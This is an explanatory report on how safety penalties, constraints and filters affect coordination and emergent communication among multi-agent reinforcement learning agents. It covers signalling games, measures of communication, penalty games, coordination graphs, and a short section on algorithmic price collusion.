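# How Safety Penalties Affect Coordination and Communication Among Learning Agents

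## Learning agents, shared tasks and safety penalties

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. Engineers apply it to warehouse robots, traffic signals, power grids and video games. The agents often develop joint behaviour that nobody programmed, such as a division of labour, a convention about who goes first, or sometimes a private code of signals. Designers also want them to avoid collisions, forbidden areas and other harm, so they add penalties, limits and filters. These measures affect the same trial-and-error process that produces the joint behaviour, and can damage that behaviour. Much of the evidence on when this happens comes from penalties with other purposes, such as saving bandwidth or discouraging failed joint moves, and only partly applies to safety.

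### Several learners at once

A single reinforcement learner observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard model of a team of agents, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, every agent chooses an action based on its own history of observations, without seeing what its teammates observe. The environment's next state depends on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions, and the whole team receives one reward. A warehouse robot in such a team can observe its own aisle but not the next one, and when the team's reward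 drops, it cannot tell whose action caused the drop.

Agents do not always share a reward. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) distinguishes cooperative settings, where the agents' goals align, from adversarial settings, where their goals conflict, and mixed settings, where their goals partly overlap. Agents with individual rewards may do well at each other's expense, in which case good coordination requires incentives to cooperate as well as skill.

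Even a team with identical goals has trouble learning. The simplest method, independent Q-learning, lets each agent keep an estimate Q(h, a) of the return from action a after history h. After each step the agent moves that estimate a little towards what it has just experienced:

Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

Here r is the reward, h′ is the history after the step, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, α sets the size of the correction and γ discounts the future. The reward also depends on the partners' actions, which the formula leaves out, so the estimate averages over the partners' behavior while the agent gathered its experience. Because the partners are learning too, their behavior keeps changing and the estimate goes out of date. Amato notes that the process may never settle, and that no known method is guaranteed to find the best joint policy when agents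 see only part of the state.

Accurate estimates do not remove the difficulty either. If both agents yielding left is as good as both yielding right, each agent rates its two options equally and cannot tell which one its partner will pick. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports a small experiment with two language models, one fine-tuned on the American rule of yielding to the right for emergency vehicles and the other on an Indian rule of yielding to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. The experiment involved no penalties, and each model's rule was workable on its own, but the two rules were incompatible.

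### How signals acquire meaning

Agents can match their choices by communicating, but those that start with no language must first coordinate on what their signals mean. Emergent communication is signalling that develops during training, with meanings that nobody assigned in advance. A protocol is the shared mapping from situations to messages and from messages to actions.

The smallest useful example is a game of the kind that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A fair coin sets the state of the world to 1 or 2. The sender sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both players win if the act matches the state and lose otherwise. The signals are cheap talk, meaning that they affect the players' payoffs only through the receiver's choice of act.

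In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues gave the players a very simple learning rule. The sender has one urn for each state, holding one ball for signal A and one for signal B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, holding one ball for each act. Each player chooses by drawing a ball at random from the urn for the state or signal they see. They then put the ball back and, if they won, add another of the same kind.

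At first the signals carry no information and the pair wins half the time. Suppose that the first win comes in state 1, with signal A and act 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two A balls and one B, and the receiver's urn for A holds two balls for act 1 and one for act 2. The chance of winning in state 1 rises from 1/2 to 11/18. In state 2 it falls to 5/12, because the receiver now favors act 1 after seeing A. For the same reason, a win in state 2 is now more likely to come through B (a chance of 1/4) than through A (1/6). The next win in state 2 will therefore probably reinforce B for that state, so learning to use A for state 1 helps the pair learn to use B for state 2. Averaged over both states, the chance of winning after the first win is 37/72, slightly above 1/2.

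The game has "babbling" equilibria, in which the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal. Argiento and colleagues proved that players who learn this way escape these equilibria. With probability 1 their share of wins tends to 100%, and each of the two possible codes emerges with probability 1/2. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes the change in terms of information. Each signal begins with zero bits about the state and ends with one bit, exactly enough to identify it.

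The proof covers only players who lose nothing by failing, so it does not apply when each wrong act or each signal carries a penalty. It does not apply to larger vocabularies either. In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) studied the same learning rule with any number of states and signals. They found that it can settle permanently on a flawed code, in which two signals mean the same thing or one signal stands for two states. One of their example codes reaches 80% of the best possible efficiency. An imperfect protocol in a safety experiment therefore does not prove that the safety measure caused the flaws. To find out, researchers need to compare it with what the same agents learn without the measure.

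Modern experiments replace the urns with neural networks, whose codes are harder to read. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes agents that learned to tell each other which of two photographs was the target. Their symbols looked like names for objects, but the agents were probably comparing shallow visual properties of the images, since after training they communicated nearly as well about blobs of random noise. Agents develop whatever code is sufficient for the task, so changing the task's rewards, for example by adding a safety penalty, may also change the code in ways that a designer would not notice by reading messages.

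### Four ways to impose safety

The most direct measure is a fixed penalty, an amount that the designer subtracts from the reward when something unsafe happens:

r′ = r − λc

The agent learns from r′ instead of the task reward r. The cost c records unsafe events, and the weight λ sets how much each one counts. For example, in one set-up in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), c is simply 1 whenever two agents are less than 0.2 apart, and 0 otherwise.

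A fixed safety penalty is hard to weight correctly. *MC-CPO* (2026), a study of a single tutoring agent, included a baseline that rewarded the pupil's engagement and subtracted 0.5 times one cost to learning and 1.0 times another. Such a sum cannot guarantee that costs stay under a limit, since enough engagement outweighs any finite penalty. According to *CSPO* (2026), also about single agents, penalty methods often need large weights that differ from problem to problem, and these can make behaviour overly conservative. Penalties are harder still to use with several agents, because an agent that holds its course is penalised when its partner swerves into it, and may learn to avoid the partner altogether.

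A safety constraint limits expected total cost without fixing a penalty weight in advance. The designer seeks the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most d. In practice, many methods still subtract a cost from the reward, but they weight it with a Lagrange multiplier. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this multiplier tends to rise when the policy breaks the limit and fall when it does not. Because the limit applies to an average, individual violations remain possible. In a team, the designer must also decide whether to give each agent its own limit or set a joint one.

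A safety filter, or shield, either removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses or checks the chosen action and replaces it if necessary. Amato contrasts this with constraints on expected cost, because a filter aims to prevent unsafe actions at every step, which matters when agents learn on real hardware. The filter does not penalize unsafe actions. It can make coordination harder because a partner may see an action that the agent's policy did not choose and draw the wrong conclusion about what the agent will do next time.

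Language-model agents allow a fourth method, a written rule. According to Amato, most multi-agent systems of this kind use a prompt to give a pretrained model the task's rules and its available actions, without any reward-based training. A safety rule such as "never pass on customer data" can go into the same prompt. Its effect depends on how the model interprets it, and two models on one team may interpret it differently. The rule doesn't reduce a reward or block any action, and if it proves too strict, there is no penalty weight to lower.

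### Preventing, breaking and reshaping coordination

When a team does worse under a safety measure, the measure may have stopped the agents from learning to coordinate, broken coordination they already had, or forced them to coordinate in a different way. All three can happen in the signalling game with one filter, a ban on signal B.

If the ban is in place from the first round, the sender can only send A, whatever the state. The receiver learns nothing about the state from the signal, so no code forms and the pair wins half the time indefinitely. If the ban arrives after the players have settled on "A means 1, B means 2", the sender must send A in state 2 as well. The receiver responds with act 1, as it has learned to, and the pair again wins half the time, but here the ban has destroyed a working code. Now suppose the designer replaces B with a new signal, C, adding one ball for it to each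 of the sender's urns and giving the receiver a new urn. In state 2, A now nearly always fails while C starts with an even chance of success, so the sender learns to use C. After a period of lower scores, the players have a code as good as the old one, with one symbol changed. If the old code had already included a synonym for B, the ban would have done it hardly any harm.

A final score cannot distinguish the first two cases, which is one reason the choice of measurements matters. The remedies also differ: a pair that never formed a code might have formed one if the ban had come later, while a pair whose code broke might have done better by training under the ban from the start, provided that another signal was available.

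Penalties can prevent coordination less obviously than bans do, by discouraging agents from practising. Suppose two robots must come close together to lift a crate. A lift earns 10 and each close approach incurs a penalty of 3, so a skilled pair nets 7 per attempt. Beginners who succeed once in five attempts average 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, while staying apart earns 0. They learn to stay apart, even though they could net 7 with practice. Without the penalty, they would have averaged 2 and kept trying.

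In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) identify a similar obstacle in safety constraints themselves, which restrict the exploration that agents need to discover how to cooperate. They gave agents a bonus for varied observations. These agents matched or beat the usual methods on the task, both with and without constraints, and cut unsafe behaviour by up to 50%. Because the experiments measured safety as well as performance, they are more direct evidence than most. They suggest that at least some of the lost coordination comes from how agents explore under a limit, and that a designer can recover it without removing the limit.

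### When coordination is itself the harm

Losing coordination is harmful for a team lifting crates, but not for sellers who ought to be competing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the word collusion for unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and its standard example is price-fixing. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports in its review of the evidence that margins went up after both local rivals had adopted the software, but not when only one had. In June 2026 ABC News, in *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026), reported a federal lawsuit that accuses Californian station operators of colluding through AI software, which is so far an allegation.

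Learning agents can reach such prices without communicating. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, start from earlier simulations in which two Q-learning sellers typically captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. They explain that Q-learning counts future rewards, so each seller can learn not to cut its price because a cut would lead to a price war. They then prove that a broad class of other learners ends up close to the competitive price. These learners drop any action that has almost always earned less than some alternative, and they cannot accept a loss now for a later gain.

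A regulator might welcome sellers of that type. But the crate-lifting robots also have to accept early losses to reach a later gain, and a learner that cannot do so would be a poor teammate. Whether a safety measure does harm by weakening coordination depends on what the agents were coordinating to do and who would be hurt by it.

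## How lost coordination and communication are measured

A safety penalty can reduce a team's earnings without making the team worse at coordinating. Suppose two delivery robots earn 100 points an hour, partly by taking shortcuts through an area reserved for people. After the designer penalises entry to that area, they earn 65. If the best safe routes would earn 80, then 20 of the 35 lost points required the shortcuts, and only the other 15 might reflect poorer coordination.

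Researchers can separate the two losses with feasible return, the reward earned by a policy that meets the safety limit. A policy that breaks the limit does not count, however much it earns. In the notation of *CSPO*, J is a policy's expected return, and J\* is the highest feasible return. The drop then splits into two parts:

J(before) − J(after) = [J(before) − J\*] + [J\* − J(after)]

The first bracket is the loss caused by the safety limit itself, and the second is the team's shortfall within that limit. Because J\* is rarely known, researchers can substitute the performance of the best safe policy that any method has found, which can only understate the shortfall.

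### The same task at equal safety

The shortfall might come from hesitant driving rather than from lost communication. To find out, the designer could fence off the area, so that robots trained without the penalty also have only safe routes, and then train teams with and without a message channel in both settings. With invented numbers, the hourly returns might be:

| Setting | With messages | Without messages | Gain from messages |
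|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced area, no penalty | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Open area, penalty | 65 | 60 | 5 |

If all four teams stay out of the area, they are equally safe. The silent teams earn the same with and without the penalty, so the whole shortfall comes from messages becoming less useful. If the silent teams had also lost 15 points, the cause would be a change in how the robots move or in coordination that needs no messages. If researchers can't use a fence, they can plot return against safety cost for each training method and compare teams at the same cost.

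*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) compared agents with and without messages, but only under a safety penalty. Each agent controlled some of the joints of one simulated robot, and a Lagrange multiplier set the penalty for exceeding a speed limit. The permitted safety cost was 25 per episode. On a two-legged robot, the return was 2,527 with messages and 982 without. But the silent runs exceeded the permitted cost, averaging 64.4, so the gap does not show what messages are worth at equal safety. On a four-legged robot with four agents, both versions had a safety cost of 0.5, which made the comparison fair. Messages made no clear difference there, with a return of 1,574 with them and 1,657 without. Because both versions were trained with the speeding penalty, neither result shows whether the penalty changed the value of messages.

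"Equal safety" also needs a careful definition. The usual benchmark rule, which *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows, counts a policy as safe if its average cost per episode is within the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has four times the allowed cost. They propose also checking the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. They also warn that a policy can lower its cost by abandoning the task, so a team that no longer does the task may be counted as safe.

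If researchers silence a trained team, its networks receive unfamiliar inputs and may fail even if the messages were useless. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, therefore recommend training teams with and without messages from scratch. Shmueli and Shperberg did this only in part: their silent agents acted without messages throughout training, but learned from a simulator that still assumed messages were available. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), a paper on route planning for many agents, instead tests trained agents by shuffling their messages. It notes that this shows what the trained policies rely on, not how well agents would do if they learned without those messages.

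A penalty can make messages useless only if they were useful without it. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, gave one agent information that its partner needed and let it send two bits per decision, with no penalties. When two humanoid robots carried an object by fixed handles, silent teams succeeded 99.9% of the time, because each robot could feel what its partner was doing. When two robot arms moved a bar and one arm could see neither the target nor the bar, teams succeeded 93.6% of the time with a hand-written code, 56.2% with a learned code and 49.4% in silence. The difference between the learned code and silence was not statistically significant. A safety experiment with these arms might therefore find that a penalty leaves the learned code's value unchanged, but only because the agents had not found a useful code before the penalty was added. The hand-written code's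 success rate shows how much a better code could have helped them.

### Signals sent and signals used

Task success alone does not show whether agents communicate. According to the review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), agents with large enough networks have memorised their environment and solved the task without using their language. Counting messages is no more reliable. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that pointed at, guided and pushed one another when they had no message channel, and others that conveyed information through the number of turns they took, regardless of what they said.

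Lowe and colleagues divide communication into two parts. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that messages change what the receiving agent does. For signalling, a common measure is the mutual information between observation o and message m:

I(O; M) = Σ p(o, m) log₂ [ p(o, m) / (p(o) p(m)) ]

This quantity rises from 0 to 1 bit in the coin-flip signalling game. It doesn't measure the receiver's response, and the receiver may be ignoring a perfectly informative sender.

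To measure listening, researchers have to intervene. They hold everything else that the listener observes fixed, change the message and record how its action probabilities π(a | o, m) shift. Lowe and colleagues call the result the causal influence of communication. For one situation o it is:

CIC(o) = Σ q(m) Σ π(a | o, m) log₂ [ π(a | o, m) / π̄(a | o) ]

Here q(m) is the weight given to each message, and π̄ is the listener's average behaviour under those weights. Lowe and colleagues set q to the speaker's probability of sending each message in that situation. If the speaker has a settled code and always sends the same message in a given situation, that message gets all the weight, and the formula returns zero however much the listener's behaviour depends on the message. With equal weights, the receiver in the coin-flip game gets the correct score of 1 bit.

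The calculation must also treat each situation separately. If a partner truthfully announces its move, the best reply may be action 1 in one game and action 2 in the next. If the calculation pools many games, the message appears unrelated to the reply, even though the listener uses it every time. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) extended the measure to all earlier messages in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, because some messages take effect only several steps later. They also rewarded agents for signalling and listening, to help them start using the channel. They caution that agents can score high on signalling or listening without doing better at the task, because a speaker can report irrelevant facts and a listener can react in ways that make the outcome worse.

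### Informative messages that nobody used

Lowe and colleagues found a clear case of signalling without listening. They trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent's reward depended on both agents' actions. Each round had new random payoffs that both agents could see. The agents exchanged messages, which did not directly affect their rewards, and then acted simultaneously. The experiment included no penalties and did not measure safety.

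In the smallest games, with two actions per agent, the agents' messages seemed to announce their plans but usually had almost no causal influence. The mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.187, compared with 0.001 for random messages. But in 89.3% of these games, the causal influence of the message was within 2% of its value for a message with no effect. With eight actions per agent, this was true in 99.9% of games.

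The researchers then trained new pairs and replaced every message with a random one before the partner saw it. The original messages still predicted their senders' actions about as well (0.198, against 0.202 in the normal version), and the average reward barely changed (1.42 against 1.43). The correlation arose because each agent computed its action and its message from the same internal layers. These layers grouped situations by the action that suited them, and the messages reflected this grouping. When the researchers gave messages a separate network, the correlation fell to 0.028. Listeners lost little by ignoring the messages, because they could already predict their partner's action almost as well from the payoffs.

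Lowe and colleagues used tiny games and do not claim that the same failure is common, but a safety experiment could go wrong in the same way. If messages become less informative under a penalty, the team may have lost only a correlation that no listener used, and listeners may have stopped responding even if messages stay informative.

Studies of language-model agents have added further controls. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) compared numbers written by other agents with random numbers presented in the same way, and found that receivers' decisions varied only with the agents' numbers. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether being influenced by a message improves an agent's answers. Models answered questions alone, then revised their answers after receiving a message. On medical questions, a small model that received a partner's full written reasoning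 corrected 80% of its wrong answers when the partner was right, but kept only 42% of its right answers when the partner was wrong. When it instead received the partner's internal states through a method called StateBridge, it corrected 54% and kept 72%. Estimated overall accuracy was almost the same, at 70.9% with written reasoning and 71.1% with StateBridge. The study imposed no safety rule, but a filter on messages could similarly make agents harder to mislead and harder to correct without visibly changing their accuracy.

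### Half the messages, the same success

Penalties for sending messages often make agents send fewer of them, which is not damage in itself. In the coin-flip game, suppose state 2 means that a person is standing in the aisle. The table compares three codes over 100 rounds, and the information calculation counts silence as a possible signal.

| Code | Messages | Successes | Bits about the state | Successes per message |
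|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for state 1, B for state 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Silence for state 1, B for state 2 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| A or B as in the first code, but only in a random half of rounds | 50 | 75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The second code is an example of compression. The receiver still learns the state in every round, because silence means state 1, and sending B instead of silence would still change what the receiver does. The third code uses just as few messages but is damaged, because the receiver can't tell the state from silence and has to guess.

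Efficiency scores can hide this difference. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes dividing the success rate by the number of communication acts, which would rank the damaged code above the original. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) divides message entropy, a measure of how varied the messages are, by the success rate, and treats lower values as better. Messages with no entropy would score zero, the best possible value, even if the team succeeded only by luck. Both scores need to be reported with the success rate.

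Compression can also change when failures happen. If the channel loses 10% of messages, the first two codes both succeed in 95% of rounds, provided that the receiver guesses when an expected signal is missing. But when a person is present, the receiver misses them 5% of the time with the original code and 10% with the compressed code, because a lost warning looks like an all-clear. With the original code, the receiver could avoid ever missing the person by stopping whenever no signal arrived. *MUTE* (2026), a method for pruning messages, tests robustness by dropping between 10% and 100% of messages and recording how often the team wins. To assess safety, researchers would also need to record the situations in which failures occur.

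### Protocol stability

A protocol is stable if speakers and listeners still understand each other when researchers pair them across points in training, random seeds and types of partner. A protocol can pass one of these three tests and fail another.

Researchers can test whether a code stays stable during training by saving copies of the agents at intervals and pairing an early speaker with a later listener. If success drops, the code has changed. They must wait to run this test until the agents have developed a code. Chauhan and Bera's learned channel used a single symbol until about 2 million training steps, and one that looked like a failure at 38% success reached 98% by 13 million steps. A penalised team that learns more slowly may therefore seem to have lost a protocol that it would have developed with more training.

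A random seed sets the chance events in a training run, such as the network's starting values. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define self-play as agents' average score with the partners they trained with, and cross-play as their average score with partners from runs with other seeds. The gap between the two scores shows how far agents depend on private conventions. In the coin-flip game, self-play reaches 100%, but two independent runs settle on opposite codes half the time and then always fail, so cross-play averages 50%. Swapping the labels A and B for one of the two agents would fix every failure.

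Separately trained neural networks can be much harder to reconcile. In a task where an aerial observer guided a ground vehicle, Chauhan and Bera measured 98.0% success in self-play and 14.4% in cross-play over 25 seeds. Relabelling the symbols closed only about 17% of the gap, and a shuffled control, which should have closed none of it, closed about 9%. But in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five seeds did about as well with each other as with their own copies. Low cross-play scores under a safety penalty are therefore evidence of damage only if the same agents score higher without the penalty.

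Partners from other seeds still come from the same training method. Wolski and colleagues varied the code of one method designed for cooperation with strangers and tested the versions in a single game. They first discarded 11 of the 22 versions because their agents played poorly even with their own partners. Among the rest, scores averaged 4.89 between seeds of the same version and 4.85 between versions, so other seeds were a fair substitute for other programmers' versions. Partners trained by a different method are a harder test. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) used ten separately trained copies for each method, because a single run can reflect luck as much as the method, and paired them with partners from several training procedures. Agents from two of the methods did well or badly depending on which procedure their partner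 came from.

High stability does not guarantee that agents are communicating. A receiver that ignores every signal and always chooses act 1 wins half its rounds with any sender, so the gap between self-play and cross-play is zero. Stability is evidence of a good protocol only when the agents also do better than they would without signals.

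## Penalties for failed joint attempts

Some joint actions earn a reward if the partners act together and a penalty if one of them acts alone. The crate-lifting robots had this kind of task, and untrained robots that were penalized for every failed lift learned to stay apart. This problem is called relative overgeneralization: learners settle on a mediocre action because it does well on average with partners who have not yet learned to coordinate. The term comes from research on evolutionary algorithms in the 2000s, according to *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024).

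Most experiments on this problem are simulations in which agents lose points for trying to catch prey or reach a target alone. The researchers report the agents' rewards but not how much harm the agents did. The results apply best to safety penalties when the unsafe event is itself a failed joint attempt, such as one robot lifting its end of a load while the other end stays on the ground.

### The penalty game

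Claus and Boutilier introduced the standard example in 1998. Two agents each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table. The penalty k is a negative number.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays 1** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent plays 2** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent plays 3** | k | 0 | 10 |

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a central controller choosing both actions would get 10 immediately. Separate learners see only what their own actions earn on average across the partner's choices. Against a partner who chooses at random, actions 1 and 3 each average (10 + 0 + k)/3, while action 2, the safe action, averages (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2/3. Action 2 therefore looks better when 10 + k is less than 2, that is, when k is below −8. With k = −30, action 1 averages −6.7, and both agents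 move towards action 2, where they earn 2 instead of 10.

Removing the penalty after the agents have settled on action 2 may not help. Suppose each agent still tries each of the other two actions 5% of the time. If the designer then sets k to 0, action 1 averages 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and action 2 averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agents stay with action 2. They would need to try the other two actions more than 2/7 of the time in total, about 29%, for action 1 to average more. If k had been 0 from the start, action 1 would have averaged 3.3 against a random partner, five times as much as action 2.

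The game is also hard because it has two equally good outcomes. An agent may be sure that its partner will play 1 or 3 without knowing which. If the agent guesses, it earns (10 + k)/2 on average, while the safe action earns 0. A penalty larger than 10 therefore makes the safe action better, even when the partner is trying to cooperate.

Learners sometimes recover part of the loss. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) describes how this happens in the climb game, a related game from 1998. Each player earns 11 if both choose A, 7 if both choose B and 5 if both choose C, but each loses 30 if one chooses A and the other B. C has the best average payoff against a random partner, so both players start with C. Player 1 then discovers that B earns 6 when player 2 plays C. Player 2 switches to B as well, and each earns 7. They stay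 at B because the first player to try A would make both lose 30.

### How reliable a partner must be

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let r be the payoff for a joint attempt, p the negative payoff for a lone one, and q the probability that the partner joins. If abstaining earns 0, an attempt averages qr + (1 − q)p, which is above 0 only if

q > |p| / (r + |p|)

For the crate-lifting robots, r was 7 and p was −3, so the threshold was 30%. As beginners, they succeeded only 20% of the time.

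The formula assumes that an agent who abstains receives no penalty. In a team with a shared reward, an abstaining agent is also penalized when its partner attempts the task alone. Abstaining then averages qp instead of 0, and the condition becomes q > |p| / (r + 2|p|). Zhu and colleagues work through a game in which a joint attempt earns 3 and a lone attempt gives both agents a penalty of 6. An attempt is worthwhile if the partner joins more than 2/5 of the time, but a partner choosing at random among three actions joins only 1/3 of the time, so both agents learn to abstain. If only the agent making the lone attempt were penalized, the threshold would be 2/3.

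The table shows how often a partner must join when a joint attempt earns 10.

| Penalty for a lone attempt | If only the lone agent pays | If both agents pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 8% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% |
| 90 | 90% | 47% |

When a failed attempt penalizes both agents, the threshold never exceeds 50%, but when it penalizes only the agent that tried alone, the threshold approaches 100% as the penalty grows. Penalizing only that agent therefore makes joint attempts harder to learn, though it may seem fairer. Safety constraints involve a similar choice, and Aydeniz and colleagues note that researchers typically set them for each agent separately.

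The probability q also changes during training. When one agent starts to abstain, attempts become less worthwhile for its partner, which then abstains more often. Above the threshold, each success encourages further attempts. A slightly larger penalty or a few unlucky early attempts can therefore determine whether a pair learns the task completely or not at all.

### Eight hunters and eight prey

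The best-known experiment on the problem is in *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020). The paper starts from the example of two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal that can injure anyone who attacks it alone. In its simulation, eight agents hunted eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid, and each agent saw only the 5 × 5 area around it. Two adjacent agents had to act at the same step to catch a prey. Each catch earned 10 points and removed both hunters from the grid, so a team could make at most four catches, worth 40 points. If an agent tried to catch a prey alone, the team received a penalty, which the researchers varied.

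The compared methods differ in how they estimate the value of a joint action. Value decomposition networks (VDN) give each agent a value for each of its own actions and add these values up. QMIX combines the agents' individual values more flexibly than by adding them. Without a penalty, VDN did as well as any other method. Its results varied more between runs as the penalty grew, and it failed completely at penalties of 1.5 and above. At a penalty of 2, three standard methods (VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning) scored 0. Agents that also learned values for pairs of actions solved the task in every run.

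With a penalty of 1.5 and a reward of 10, the shared-payment formula makes an attempt worthwhile if a partner joins more than about 12% of the time. An untrained partner that chooses evenly among its six actions tries to catch about one time in six, but it can only help if it is next to the same prey, and early in training it often isn't.

The teams that scored 0 lost all 40 available points because they failed to coordinate. The penalty does not lower the highest feasible return, which is 40 points at every penalty level because a perfect team never attempts a catch alone. The teams that scored 0 had stopped trying to catch anything, so they incurred no penalties and looked as safe as a perfect team.

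Later work found the same pattern at different penalty values. In *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), VDN learned a predator-prey task with a penalty of 2 and failed only when the penalty was 4. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight agents with penalties from 0 to 5. All methods did well without a penalty. As the penalty grew, existing methods avoided catching prey and their return fell to about 0. One of them, a version of QMIX that gives some joint actions more weight in training, worked at moderate penalties, and the paper's new method still worked at 5. The penalty a team can tolerate thus depends on the task and the learning method, so a designer cannot copy a safe value from another experiment.

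### Tasks in which one agent's effort still counts

Böhmer and colleagues also tested their pairwise method on six battle maps from the video game StarCraft II. It did about as well as VDN on almost all of them. If relative overgeneralization had been a problem there, VDN should have failed and the pairwise method should have done much better, so the researchers concluded that the benchmark very probably does not have the problem. They did not test why, but one plausible reason is that a unit that attacks alone still does some damage, so early attempts do not look worthless.

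Caution about partners can even improve cooperation when one agent's effort can replace another's. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) studied agents that share a reward but are each penalized for their own effort. Such an agent may free-ride by leaving the work to its partner. They made each agent plan for a partner that behaves somewhat worse than usual. A free-rider does worst when its partner stops working, so a cautious agent does more of the work itself.

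In one example, two robots push an object towards a target. Each robot loses points for its own effort, and both lose points if the combined push is too weak or too strong. Without caution, the average combined push is 67% of what the task needs. In a version with fixed randomness in the robots' choices, the robots do best when caution raises the average push to 80%. More caution brings the push closer to 100%, but each robot then loses more points for the extra effort than it gains from the stronger push.

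The penalty game has the opposite structure. A hunter that expects its partner to hold back has less reason to attack, so caution leads both to abstain. Before adding a penalty that makes agents cautious, a designer can ask whether an agent should do more or do nothing if its partner fails. Caution may help if the agent should do more, as with pushing, but it is likely to prevent the joint action if the agent should do nothing. Qu and colleagues measured rewards and cooperation with new partners, not accidents, so their results do not show that such caution makes agents safer.

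### Learning values for joint actions

The methods that failed in the hunting task could not have represented the right values even with perfect information. If a joint action's value is the sum of two individual values, then the values of "both attempt" and "both abstain" must have the same total as the values of the two outcomes in which only one agent attempts. With a penalty of 2, the first total is 10 + 0 = 10 and the second is −2 − 2 = −4, so training can only find the values that best fit the common combinations. Early in training, joint attempts are rare, so this fit undervalues them. QMIX allows more than addition, but it still requires that switching to an action with a higher individual value never lowers the team's value. Attempting is better than abstaining if the partner attempts and worse if the partner abstains, so no single ranking of the two actions is right in both cases.

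Deep coordination graphs, the method that solved the task, add a value for each pair of agents:

Q(a) = average of fᵢ(aᵢ) + average of fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The pair value fᵢⱼ can be high when both agents attempt a catch and low when only one does. To choose a joint action, the agents repeatedly send each other numbers rating each option until each can choose its own action. This takes computation and a working connection at every step, so the method suits a central controller or agents that can exchange data while they act. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 28 for eight agents to 4,950 for a hundred.

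Leaving out pairs saves computation but makes success depend on chance. When Böhmer and colleagues connected the agents only in a ring, a line or a star, some runs came close to the maximum score and others scored 0. They suggest that in the failed runs, the first successful catches happened between agents that shared no pair value. Those agents could not record that the catch depended on both of them, and they soon stopped trying. A method that learned one value for the joint actions of all eight agents learned the task but needed much more experience.

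Pair values were enough because a catch takes two hunters. Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested tasks that require six agents to agree. In their version of the climb game, incomplete attempts earned 0 but carried no penalty, and a network with values for all pairs found the best joint action. In their penalty game, the team earned 6 if all six agents chose the same one of two good actions, 3 if all chose the safe action, and −6 if they mixed the two good ones. Only 2 of the 729 joint actions earned 6, while 62 earned −6. No network built from individual, pair or three-agent values found either optimum. The all-pairs network did worst, choosing a joint action worth 0, while the sum of individual values chose the safe action. The networks were trained on randomly drawn joint actions,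 so they failed because of limits on what they could represent, not because agents gave up on joint attempts.

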